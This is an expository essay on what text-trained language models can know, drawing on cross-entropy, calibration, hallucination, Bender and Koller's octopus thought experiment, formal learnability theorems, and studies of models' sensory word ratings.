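# What Language Models Trained on Human Text Can Know, and Why They Are Overconfident

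## How a model learns from text, and what it means for it to be overconfident

A large language model is a computer program that estimates what comes next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Many of the newest models also take in images and sound, but they still learn mostly from writing, so what they contain about chemistry or the French Revolution comes from people who noticed it, believed it and wrote it down. Researchers disagree about how much of the world this writing captures, and about why chatbots sound so sure of themselves. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, observe that models tend to state falsehoods in the same confident phrasing as truths, so the phrasing does little to help a reader tell them apart.

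### Learning by prediction

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) mentions a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". For any sequence of tokens, the model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and those probabilities add up to 1. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", an example from *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), a good model puts most of its probability on "Neil". When "Neil" is added and the model is run again, most of the probability goes to "Armstrong". A chatbot writes whole paragraphs by repeatedly drawing a token at random according to these probabilities and adding it to the text. Nothing in this procedure distinguishes fact from fiction, so the model completes another of Shanahan's examples, "After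 the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", with "the Shire" in the same way.

Models acquire this skill in pretraining. Engineers feed a model enormous amounts of text, compare its prediction at each position with the token that came next, and adjust its parameters (hundreds of billions of numbers) so that the prediction would be slightly better next time. Nobody has to label sentences true or false, because the model learns facts that help it predict. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that general knowledge, chemistry and simple logic can all take the form of a next-token problem ("Paris is the capital of ..."), so a model learns them as it learns to predict well. The resulting model is called a base model.

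The cost of a miss has a precise form, called cross-entropy. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. A token forecast at 100% costs nothing, one forecast at 50% costs 0.69, and one forecast at 1% costs 4.6. Now suppose that a certain passage continues with A 70% of the time and with B the other 30%, and that the model puts probability $q$ on A. Its average cost is

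$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1-q)$$

The slope of this curve, $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q = 0.7$, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.61. So the best forecast is the true proportion. A forecast of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 90% gives 0.76, and 99% gives 1.39, and the loss grows without limit as the forecast approaches 100%. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this reasoning from tokens to whole answers. If a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from the answers it rates most likely. They argue that pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement.

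However, the forecast reflects what people write, whether or not it is true. If 70% of writers make a popular mistake, the forecast that minimizes training loss gives that mistake a probability of 70%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) assumes that any large body of training text contains errors and half-truths, and that base models may reproduce them.

### From base model to assistant

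A base model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with another question. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Keller and Eisenmann describe the usual methods: further training on examples of instructions and good responses; reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate outputs and the model shifts towards the kind they prefer; and, for reasoning models, training to produce a long stretch of working before the answer. Reinforcement learning replaces cross-entropy with a reward, which can favour very different probabilities. In the 70/30 case, suppose the model receives one point for each right answer and answers A with probability $q$. Since A is right 70% of the time, the expected reward is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1$, so the model does best by always answering A. In 2022, Shanahan regarded a model after human feedback as still a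 model of the distribution of human language, only slightly perturbed. Much of the dispute about where overconfidence comes from is over whether the change in the model's confidence is slight.

### What "know" can mean here

A modest sense of the word will do for most purposes: a model knows something if it gives true answers about it reliably, and for reasons that carry over to new cases. The second half of that condition excludes quite a lot. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, asked GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. In ten tries out of ten it chose the ball on the box, which is correct. They then asked about a sphere and a cube, which is the same physical situation in less common words, and in eight tries out of ten it chose the cube on the sphere. Their guess is that the model may have been comparing how plausible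 the phrases were, which works for familiar phrases and fails for rare ones. (GPT-4 is long out of date. The example is useful for what the definition rules out, and newer models may well pass it.)

Philosophers have stricter definitions of knowledge, and whether a model knows something depends on which one is used. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) applied several to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant model from Meta. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. If knowing a fact requires accepting nothing that contradicts it, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. If knowing requires only that the belief mostly leads to correct predictions on relevant matters, the model does know it, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right. Fierro and colleagues also asked about a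 hundred people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, whether present language models know anything. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes; among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. Both groups were more willing to say that a language model could know things in principle.

A harder underlying question is whether models have beliefs at all. Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* makes the best-known case for doubt. It argues that the likelihood of "Burundi" following "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is a fact about words, and that a model by itself cannot check any sentence against the world. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further, arguing that if models have implicit beliefs, those beliefs are about correlations between tokens. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan clarifies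 that he was making a point about how to use the word "belief", and that the word fits better as a system gains cameras, tools and the ability to check things for itself. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have degrees of belief but find the evidence inconclusive.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes a more practical approach and asks whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do. The method is to give a model many different prompts about the same case, such as a patient who may have chronic kidney disease, and check whether a single number for how strongly the model "believes" the patient has the disease can reconstruct all its responses. If the responses are incoherent, no such number exists. A model can fail this test, which makes the test more useful than most of the argument over the word "belief". Much of the work on overconfidence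 can proceed without settling whether models have beliefs, because a confidence figure can be accurate or inaccurate either way.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model can give a word a probability of only 5% because it lacks knowledge or because other words would also fit. Ahdritz and colleagues imagine a model that writes "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland" while giving "Finland" only 5%. The right answer is Sweden, and more training text could have supplied it. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge is called epistemic. Suppose the same model writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes" with 5% on "lakes". The other 95% may be spread over "landscapes", "cities", "people" and other reasonable words, and no amount of study would reveal which one a given writer was about to choose. Uncertainty inherent in what is being predicted is called aleatoric. *Reliable and Responsible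 Foundation Models* (2026) uses the textbook example of a fair coin, where no further information would let a forecaster do better than 50%.

A language model can be uncertain about how to phrase an answer while having no doubt about the fact. When asked for the capital of France, it may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty too crude for language models. That seems fair, though the distinction still captures what matters most to a user, which is whether the question had an answer.

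A model's internal activity may help show whether it is uncertain because it lacks knowledge or because several wordings would do. Ahdritz and colleagues compared a small model with a larger one of the same family and picked out tokens where the small model was uncertain. If the large model was nearly certain, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic, because the token was evidently predictable with more knowledge. They then trained simple classifiers to recognise those tokens from the small model's internal activity alone. The classifiers were highly accurate on Wikipedia text and still did well on computer code, which was not in their training data. A different test, which used no larger model, placed a candidate answer earlier in the prompt, on the theory that a model will copy the answer if it lacks knowledge but not if it faces an open choice of words. This beat a simple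 baseline on Meta's LLaMA models (a score of about 0.70 against 0.55, where 0.5 is chance) but failed on another family, Pythia. The classifiers' labels depend on the larger model, which has gaps of its own, and the researchers say that the classifiers miss too much on realistic text to be practical. Even so, the result suggests that a network can contain some information about what it doesn't know that its answers don't express.

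### Calibration, overconfidence and hallucination

Judging whether a model is overconfident requires a way to measure its confidence. Keeling and Street distinguish three. A researcher can ask the model how sure it is, which gives its verbalised confidence. The researcher can also ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes back. If the model answers "David Fincher" to "Who directed Fight Club?" in 40 of 100 tries and names other directors in the rest, its confidence in Fincher is about 40%. Finally, the researcher can present a statement as true or false and read off the probability of the token "True". These measures need not agree, so a model can look overconfident by only some of them.

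A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Kalai and colleagues borrow an illustration from the statistician Philip Dawid. When a good forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time, and the same holds for every other figure the forecaster uses. A model is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right.

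Calibration is separate from accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 obscure questions with 30% confidence in each answer and gets 30 right. It is perfectly calibrated, even though most of its answers are wrong. If it answers 100 easy questions with 99% confidence in each answer and gets 90 right, it is much more accurate but overconfident by nine percentage points. A user who took the 99% at face value would expect one error, not ten. A calibrated forecast can also be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Calibration also depends on the set of questions, so a model can be calibrated on trivia and overconfident on mathematics.

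A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a model. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Each reply reads like a fact, though together they look like guesses from a wide spread of dates. Measuring the model's confidence by how often it repeated an answer would have shown very little confidence. So a model can hallucinate while its underlying probabilities are quite modest, and the overconfidence is then in the unqualified wording of the reply.

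### Two disputes

The first dispute is whether a model can learn about the world from text alone. *Large Language Epistemology*, an essay from the blog Humble Knowledge, compares a language model to someone who has spent a lifetime on a spaceship reading about forests and watching films of them. Such a person would be reliable when repeating what they had read or seen, but liable to make odd mistakes when drawing new conclusions. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats models as transmitters of knowledge that people have already worked out, no better than the data behind them. Yildirim and Paul take seriously, but do not endorse, an opposing argument. A model has far too few parameters to memorise its training text, so it must compress it, and one good way to compress what people write about falling objects is to work out how objects fall.

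The other dispute is about where overconfidence comes from. It may come from the text, if people mostly write when they are sure and seldom record that they do not know. It may also come from the training objective. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model fitted to perfectly accurate text would still produce falsehoods, because some facts, like birthdays, follow no pattern. But their argument assumes a roughly calibrated base model, so it explains false statements more directly than misplaced confidence. A third possible source is later training, where most tests give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know". If the text is the source, changing how tests are graded would not remove the cause. If later training is the source, the base model was already better calibrated, and the task is to preserve that calibration.

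## Can the world be learned from text? The two cases

People who doubt that a model can learn about the world from text have different objections. Some say that it could never connect the word "coconut" to a coconut. Others say that it would get facts wrong, or repeat the mistakes of the people it learned from. An argument can succeed on one of these points without affecting the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

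### The octopus

The best-known sceptical argument is a thought experiment by two computational linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the initials stand for natural language understanding). They separate form, which is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they define as a relation:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions, $I$ is the set of purposes people can have in using them, and $M$ contains every pair $(e, i)$ in which expression $e$ can serve purpose $i$. Someone who hears "Open the window!" understands it by inferring from the words the speaker's wish for an open window. Both the wish and the window are outside language. A model trained only on text gets $e$ but never $i$, so Bender and Koller conclude that it has nothing to learn $M$ from.

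In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen either island and knows no English at first, but it is good at statistics and in time learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well, but then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult. The octopus does not know what coconuts or ropes are, so it sends back "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to do with similar messages. A accepts this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus cannot give any. When Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into a demo of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it produced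 "You're not going to get away with this!"

This story contains two different failures. The octopus could not pick out a coconut from a pile of objects, and it could not say anything useful about the bear. The first failure can occur without the second. Imagine a world that is the exact mirror image of this one. Most people there write with the hand that we would call the left, but they call it the right, and their libraries match ours word for word. A reader with only the books could not tell which world the books came from, and so could not know which side the word "left" refers to. That reader could still answer every written question about left and right correctly, including which side of the road people drive on in Japan.

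So Bender and Koller have good grounds for saying that text alone does not connect words to the things they refer to. They also claim that the octopus's messages will eventually diverge from those of someone who knows the islands. That is a prediction about behaviour, so it needs different support. They would need to show that there are worlds that look alike in writing but require different answers.

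### Worlds that produce the same text

Let $w$ be a complete description of a world, and let $t = g(w)$ be everything that people in that world have written. A reader, human or machine, who has only the text gives an answer $r(t)$ to some question. Now take two worlds with the same text:

$$g(w_1) = g(w_2) \;\Rightarrow\; r(g(w_1)) = r(g(w_2))$$

The reader gives the same answer in both, so if the right answers differ, the reader is wrong in at least one. This is true however intelligent the reader is, so a larger model has the same limitation.

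The far side of the Moon is a real example. The Moon always keeps roughly the same face towards the Earth, and in 1958 nobody had seen most of the far side. In one possible world it had broad dark plains like those on the near side, and in another it had almost none. Nothing written by then depended on which was true. In October 1959 the Soviet probe Luna 3 photographed the far side, and the pictures showed very few dark plains. Someone who had read every book and journal up to 1958 would probably have expected many, reasonably enough, because the near side has plenty.

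In practice the same world could have led people to write many different things, so the argument needs a version with probabilities. After reading text $t$, the odds between two worlds are

$$\frac{P(w_1 \mid t)}{P(w_2 \mid t)} = \frac{P(t \mid w_1)}{P(t \mid w_2)} \times \frac{P(w_1)}{P(w_2)}$$

If both worlds were equally likely to produce the text, the first fraction on the right is 1, and reading the text does not change the odds. The reader can still guess, but only from prior assumptions, such as a preference for simple or uniform worlds. For the Moon, those assumptions favor the wrong answer.

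I think this argument supports sceptics less than it first appears to. It applies to sight as well as to text, because two worlds that send the same light into an eye also look the same. So it cannot show that text is a uniquely poor source of knowledge about the world. The dispute is then about how many different worlds produce the same text, and whether anyone cares about the differences between them.

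A fact can also be missing from every book and still affect what the books contain. By 1845 nobody had written down where an eighth planet was. But astronomers had recorded the positions of Uranus for decades, and those positions differed slightly from the predicted ones. Urbain Le Verrier used the records to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune within a degree of the prediction. A world without Neptune would have produced different records of Uranus, so a good enough reader could tell the two worlds apart.

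### Two theorems

Bender and Koller's second thought experiment is about a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub. They define a program's meaning as the function from its inputs to its outputs, and the model gets no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. A common reply is that real code is full of tests. Programmers mostly write tests they expect to pass, so a model can learn from lines like `x = 3; assert x == 3` which expressions have equal values.

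*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines how far this reply holds. It gives a hypothetical learner access to an oracle, which is better than any real collection of code because it can report whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context. The learner must turn each expression into an internal representation using a finite number of queries. It must then determine, from the representations alone and without further queries, whether two expressions are equal in any context where both make sense.

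This works for some languages. In simple arithmetic, "2+6" has the value 8 wherever it appears. Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if each of its expressions has the same value in every valid context. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether each one equals "2+6", stops at the first match, and records its position. When it does the same for "5+3", it stops at the same string and records the same position. The search always ends, because at worst the learner reaches the expression it started with. So a finite number of questions is enough for any strongly transparent language.

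Merrill and colleagues then built a family of languages for which no finite number of questions is enough. Each language consists of tiny programs that check whether some number $n$ is less than a constant $m$, which is fixed within the language but hidden from the learner. The constant $m$ may be any whole number or infinity. The learner has to work out for which values of $n$ the check has the same value as "True". Suppose that $m$ is infinite and the learner has tested various values of $n$ up to 1,000, with the oracle confirming equality every time. The oracle would have given the same answers if $m$ were 1,001, so the learner ends up with the same representations in both cases. Yet at $n = 2{,}000$ the check is true if $m$ is infinite and false if $m$ is 1,001. More questions don't help, because $m$ could always be just above the largest number tested. This is the argument about indistinguishable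 worlds again, with a proof that no finite number of questions can rule out every such pair.

The result refutes the idea that tests embedded in text must always be enough in principle, but its scope is narrow. It concerns a family of languages with an unknown constant, and any single language in the family is easy for a learner that is given the constant in advance. If $n$ cannot exceed a known limit, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of one million. The definition of success is also very strict. A learner that is right about every number up to a trillion and wrong beyond that counts as a failure, just like one that is always wrong. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect those to be harder, and they leave a probabilistic version as an open question.

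A newer theorem does deal in probabilities. In August 2026, Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, put an upper limit on how often anyone can recover what a speaker meant from the words alone. They model one turn of communication. A speaker in context $C$ intends meaning $M$ and produces utterance $U$, and the listener shares the same context. "Context" covers everything except the current utterance, including the surroundings, who is speaking, and whatever the two said earlier. Uncertainty about the meaning, once the words are known, splits into two parts:

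$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The first part is ambiguity that remains even for a listener who has the full context. Cheng and Cotterell assume that it is small, because people mostly understand each other. The second part is what the context would clear up and the words by themselves cannot. If there are $|\mathcal{M}|$ possible meanings, the probability $p$ of naming the right one from the words alone satisfies

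$$p \le 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)}$$

where $H_2(p)$ is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no event with probability $p$.

Cheng and Cotterell borrow an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" and means that someone should bring him one. Suppose that, to someone who can't see the building site, the shout is equally likely to mean "bring a slab", "take this slab away", "watch out for the slab" or "that's a slab". Then $H(M \mid U)$ is 2 bits and the formula gives a maximum $p$ of 25%, while someone on the site gets it right every time. The 25% limit applies to any representation of the word "Slab!", however large the model and however much text it was trained on. Cheng and Cotterell prove a similar limit for meanings that vary continuously, like colours, where success means coming within a set distance of the right one.

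They tested the limits on real language as well as artificial examples. Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, and about a fifth of 904,996 short lines from Chinese television subtitles omit one. The task was to identify which of 12 pronouns the speaker had in mind from the line alone. The theoretical ceiling on accuracy was about 93%. A crude rule, which copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I", scored 85%, and classifiers using the internal activity of six models with up to 14 billion parameters did little better. In a second test, one player had described one of three coloured chips to another. The ceiling for landing close to the intended colour was 70%, and again no model exceeded it.

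The mathematics seems sound to me, but the title claims more than the theorem proves. A person who found the word "Slab!" on a scrap of paper would face the same 25% limit. Language models usually also have the preceding paragraphs or the earlier conversation, which the theorem counts as context, and Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of adding context to future work. A novel, for example, often describes the room in which its characters speak. The theorem also concerns what speakers mean, not what is true, and as Bender and Koller point out, speakers can be mistaken or lying. A model could learn a great deal that is false even if it recovered every writer's meaning perfectly. It could also learn the boiling point of water from a text without working out what a pronoun in it refers to.

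### The mistakes of one's own age

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that an AI trained on human text can inherit people's mistaken ways of thinking. They imagine training an AI on the reasoning and expert answers of earlier periods. Five thousand years ago, it might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and a thousand years ago in terms of God. Three hundred years ago it would have used Newton's mechanics, and fifty years ago quantum mechanics. To move beyond the prevailing ideas each time, people had to make hypotheses, run experiments and observe the results. Silver and Sutton argue that a system that cannot do this will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge", however sophisticated it is.

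Silver and Sutton propose that AI systems learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. People now often judge an answer before anyone has tried it. Silver and Sutton would rather reward a health assistant according to a user's resting heart rate and sleep than according to experts' opinions of its advice, because experts cannot reward a good idea they fail to appreciate. Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more through trial and error with a proof-checking system.

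Le Verrier's career is a good test of this argument. He found Neptune at a desk, from records of what other people had seen through telescopes, so new knowledge can come from old text. In 1859 he used much the same method on small irregularities in Mercury's orbit and predicted another planet, later named Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it doesn't exist, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier had made both predictions from records, and it took further observations to show that only the first was right. So I think Silver and Sutton are right that correcting ideas requires contact with the world, but a reader can get further beyond the ideas of its age than they suggest.

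How widely their remedy applies is a separate question. Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods with plenty of computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge, with chess and Go among its examples. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, objects that programs can generate the information they need in games but not in language. A Go program can play another million games against itself, and the rules determine who won each one. A language model can generate another million summaries to practise the format, but the facts in them have to keep coming from people, because human knowledge is a large part of what the model is modelling. Mathematics is close to the Go end of this range, since a proof checker can test a proof immediately. History is at the other end, since no experiment will recover a conversation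 from 1793 that nobody wrote down.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make a more sweeping sceptical case in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They divide human judgment into seven stages and argue that language models differ from people at every one. In their account, models start from text rather than perception and social life (grounding), cut strings into tokens rather than take in situations (parsing), and rely on statistical associations rather than memories, concepts and an early sense of how objects and minds behave (experience). The paper also argues that models have no emotions or goals (motivation), do not reason about causes (causality), do not notice when they are unsure and cannot decline to judge (metacognition), and do not care about the consequences of being wrong (value). It coins the word "Epistemia" for the result, in which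 plausible language replaces evaluation and the user gets the feeling of knowing without doing the work.

Only some of the seven matter to whether a model can learn facts. Goals and values aren't necessary, since a thermometer has neither and still measures the temperature correctly. Grounding, experience and causality bear directly on the question, and the disagreement about them is partly empirical. The claim about metacognition looks too strong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that models have no internal monitoring of uncertainty, but Ahdritz and colleagues used classifiers to find some information about a model's ignorance in its internal activity, though this is less than human self-monitoring.

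Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe text generation mathematically, as a random walk from token to token on a graph. They conclude that a model produces true statements only when probable wording happens to coincide with fact or when something external constrains it. The walk describes the output accurately, but it would fit anything that produces words one at a time, including a person typing. The probabilities at each step depend on all the preceding text, and the description doesn't specify how the model computes them. If a model worked out an orbit internally and then assigned 99% probability to the correct position, its output would still be a walk on a graph.

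In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi makes the same case with an experiment. He and his colleagues had 50 people and six language models rate the credibility of news sources and explain their ratings. The models often reached similar ratings to people, but their explanations drew on patterns in language, while people mentioned outside facts and past events. This is suggestive, but a model's explanation is also generated text and may have little to do with how the model arrived at the rating. Quattrociocchi also asks readers to imagine a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never touched a body. Most people would not want this doctor to examine them, but the doctor's opinion on a written case history may still be useful, since many of those reports record what other doctors saw and felt.

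### The case that text contains the world

The most quoted version of the optimistic view comes from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. In an interview that appears in Stack Overflow's *Do large language models know what they are talking about?*, he said of the text on which models train, "This text is actually a projection of the world." He reasoned that people with hopes and motives, in particular situations, produced the text. To learn the correlations between words well, a model therefore has to form some compressed representation of the process behind them, even though it may look as though it is learning only the correlations.

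"Projection" is a good word here because a projection loses information. A cylinder can cast a circular shadow or a rectangular one, and nobody can tell from a single shadow that it came from a cylinder. With enough shadows from different angles, one can work out the shape, which is roughly how a CT scanner builds an image of the inside of a body from X-rays. Large collections of text similarly contain many accounts of the same things by people with different interests. A city appears in timetables, novels, property listings and complaints about traffic, and each narrows down what the city could be like. This is good support for the optimistic view when people have described something from many sides, but not when they had no observations to describe, as with the far side of the Moon in 1958, which nobody had yet seen.

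Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, pushed the argument further in a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He argued that predicting what people write can demand more ability than writing it. One of his examples is a list of entries that each give the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. To write the entry "10403, 101, 103", someone chose two primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that predicts the entry from left to right gets 10403 first and has to find its factors. If the primes are large enough, no known method can do this in a reasonable time. Another example is the results section of a scientific paper. The scientists ran the experiment and wrote down what happened, but a model that predicts their results from the earlier sections has to forecast the outcome of the experiment.

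When a model predicts a paper's results section and training corrects the prediction, the correction comes indirectly from the experiment. The model cannot choose which experiment to run and gets only what the scientists reported, but this is still a form of feedback from the world. It weakens Silver and Sutton's contrast between text and experience, and it counters the idea that a text predictor can never exceed the people who wrote its text.

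But a model will not necessarily learn every ability that perfect prediction requires. No model will learn to factor 600-digit numbers just because doing so would lower its training loss. When prediction is too hard, a model can still lower its loss by spreading its probability over the plausible continuations. Yudkowsky acknowledged this limit for large primes, and claimed only that the pressure towards greater ability does not stop at the human level. Only experiments can show how much chemistry a model learns from predicting chemistry papers. A model that predicts text perfectly must also predict people's errors, which raises the problem of inherited falsehoods.

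Predicting text might not require any contact with the world. In *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, the cognitive scientist Barenholtz asks readers to imagine that archaeologists dig up tablets in an unknown script and that someone finds an algorithm that predicts the right half of each tablet from the left. This would be a remarkable discovery, but people would still ask what the symbols mean. Barenholtz compares the tablets to the internet and the algorithm to a language model. He concludes that language can generate more language without referring to anything outside itself, and that it may work this way in people too.

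I think the example supports his conclusion less well than he believes. Suppose each tablet records rainfall on its left half and the harvest on its right. An algorithm that predicts the right half would contain the relationship between rain and grain, even if nobody alive could read the script. Like the octopus, the algorithm would not connect its symbols to actual barley. But it would have learned something about how that world worked, and anyone who later deciphered the script could use it.

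### A better-read octopus, and people who were told

In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) reply directly to Bender and Koller. They accept that an octopus that had heard only two islanders would be helpless when the bear appeared. But if it had also tapped a transatlantic internet cable and spent 20 years reading all the world's web traffic, they think it would probably have something useful to say about bears and sticks. Many people have written about bear attacks, and the octopus could combine their advice with descriptions of sticks.

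The "singleton fallacy" in Sahlgren and Carlsson's title is the assumption that understanding is a single thing. Someone who understands the word "door" may be able to use it correctly in sentences, point to a door, or realise that a person with a heavy box who shouts "Door!" wants the door opened. They say that a text-only model can have the first ability but not those that involve recognising things or acting. They see no reason in principle not to count the first as real understanding. They add that if a speaker's intentions affect their choice of words, the effects are in the text for a model to learn. If the intentions had no effect on the words, other people couldn't pick them up from the words either.

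That last step overlooks that people also use their surroundings to work out what a speaker intends, as Cheng and Cotterell's pronouns illustrate, so an intention can be obvious to a listener and leave only a faint trace in the words. On the bear, I think Sahlgren and Carlsson are right. The octopus's failure depends heavily on how little it has read, though Bender and Koller presented it as a failure in principle. Sensible answers from today's chatbots are not a fair test of this, because Bender and Koller were writing about systems trained only to predict strings, while most chatbots have also been trained with human feedback and many on images. A fair test would use a base model trained on text alone.

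Another reply is that people also learn most of their facts from what others tell them. Nobody remembers being born, so everyone takes their birthday on trust. Few people have measured the distance to the Sun or met anyone who fought at Waterloo. If testimony cannot give knowledge, then most people know very little about history, geography or science either. Sahlgren and Carlsson make the related point that people store and pass on experience through language, so learning from language is already learning about the world.

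The usual response is that words learned from other words have to connect with experience somewhere, and a person who reads about Antarctica has at least felt cold. Bender and Koller cite the philosopher Stevan Harnad's remark that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. Stack Overflow discusses Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two and later wrote about red as the colour of warm blood and also of hell and hate. Nearly everything she knew about red came from what other people told her, which favours the optimists. But she understood what they told her partly through her experience of touch and warmth, which a text-only model doesn't have.

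Her example also suggests that fairly little experience may be needed, since a few senses gave her access to a great deal of what people had written about the others. But learning from testimony requires some way to tell good witnesses from bad. A person can ask a witness to explain, compare the account with their own experience, or go and check. During pretraining, a model can only compare texts with one another, which works when errors are scattered but fails when most writers make the same one.

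### Where the two sides part

Both sides accept that text captures only part of the world. Sahlgren and Carlsson say that a text-only model cannot leave its textual world, and Sutskever's description of text as a "projection" of the world implies that some information is lost. On the other side, Bender and Koller allow that whatever the octopus has learned reflects what the islanders meant, and Silver and Sutton say that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level.

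Sceptics and optimists differ about how much is missing from text. Some omissions are private or accidental, like what a particular farmer ate for breakfast in 1700, and few people will mind that a model lacks them. Others are systematic. Cyclists can't easily say how they keep their balance, and a craftsman's feel for when the clay is too wet may never get into a manual. People also tend not to mention what everyone present can see, so very ordinary facts can be rarer in writing than strange ones. Sceptics think these gaps run through most of everyday life, while optimists think so many people have written so much that even an obvious fact will have come up somewhere, in a children's book, an instruction leaflet or a lawsuit.

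The other disagreement is about inference, and I suspect it matters more. Neptune, Vulcan and the far side of the Moon were all once missing from human text. A good reader could have inferred Neptune, would have been tempted to infer Vulcan, which does not exist, and had no evidence either way about the far side of the Moon. Optimists expect most missing facts to resemble Neptune, because facts about the world are connected and a false guess tends to conflict with something else people have recorded. Sceptics expect more cases like Vulcan, because a model will fill a gap with whatever best fits the prevailing ideas, and the result will read just as well as the truth.

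The general arguments can't settle which case is more common. They show that there is a limit to what any reader can learn from text, but not how far present models are from it. Finding out takes experiments on particular subjects, such as what text-only models have learned about colours and maps, or what vintage models can work out about discoveries made after their training text ends.

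## What text-trained models have learned and what they miss

Experimental results on what models have learned from text vary by subject. Human sensation is among the easiest subjects to study, because psychologists have already collected large sets of ratings that researchers can compare with a model's.

### Sensations and movements

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and four language models rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Seven scales measure general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is and how easy it is to picture. Six measure how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, and five measure how much they experience it through actions of a particular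 body part, such as the hands or the torso. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 raters and one with 3,500, and the models got much the same instructions as the people.

People rate words differently, so the researchers used agreement between people as the benchmark. For each scale, they compared how similarly two people ranked the words with how similarly a model and a person did. Four models and seven general scales gave 28 comparisons, and in 16 of them there was no credible evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, all six involving GPT-4. On pleasantness and excitement, all four models agreed with individual raters more closely than the raters agreed with each other. That may be because a model's answer is close to an average opinion,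 while each person has quirks.

Even so, models trained only on text had learned something about the senses. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports correlations between the models' ratings and the average human rating, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The median correlation for GPT-3.5 was 0.64 on the general scales and 0.35 on the sensory and motor scales. For GPT-4, the medians were 0.77 and 0.57. On the visual scale, the correlation was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4.

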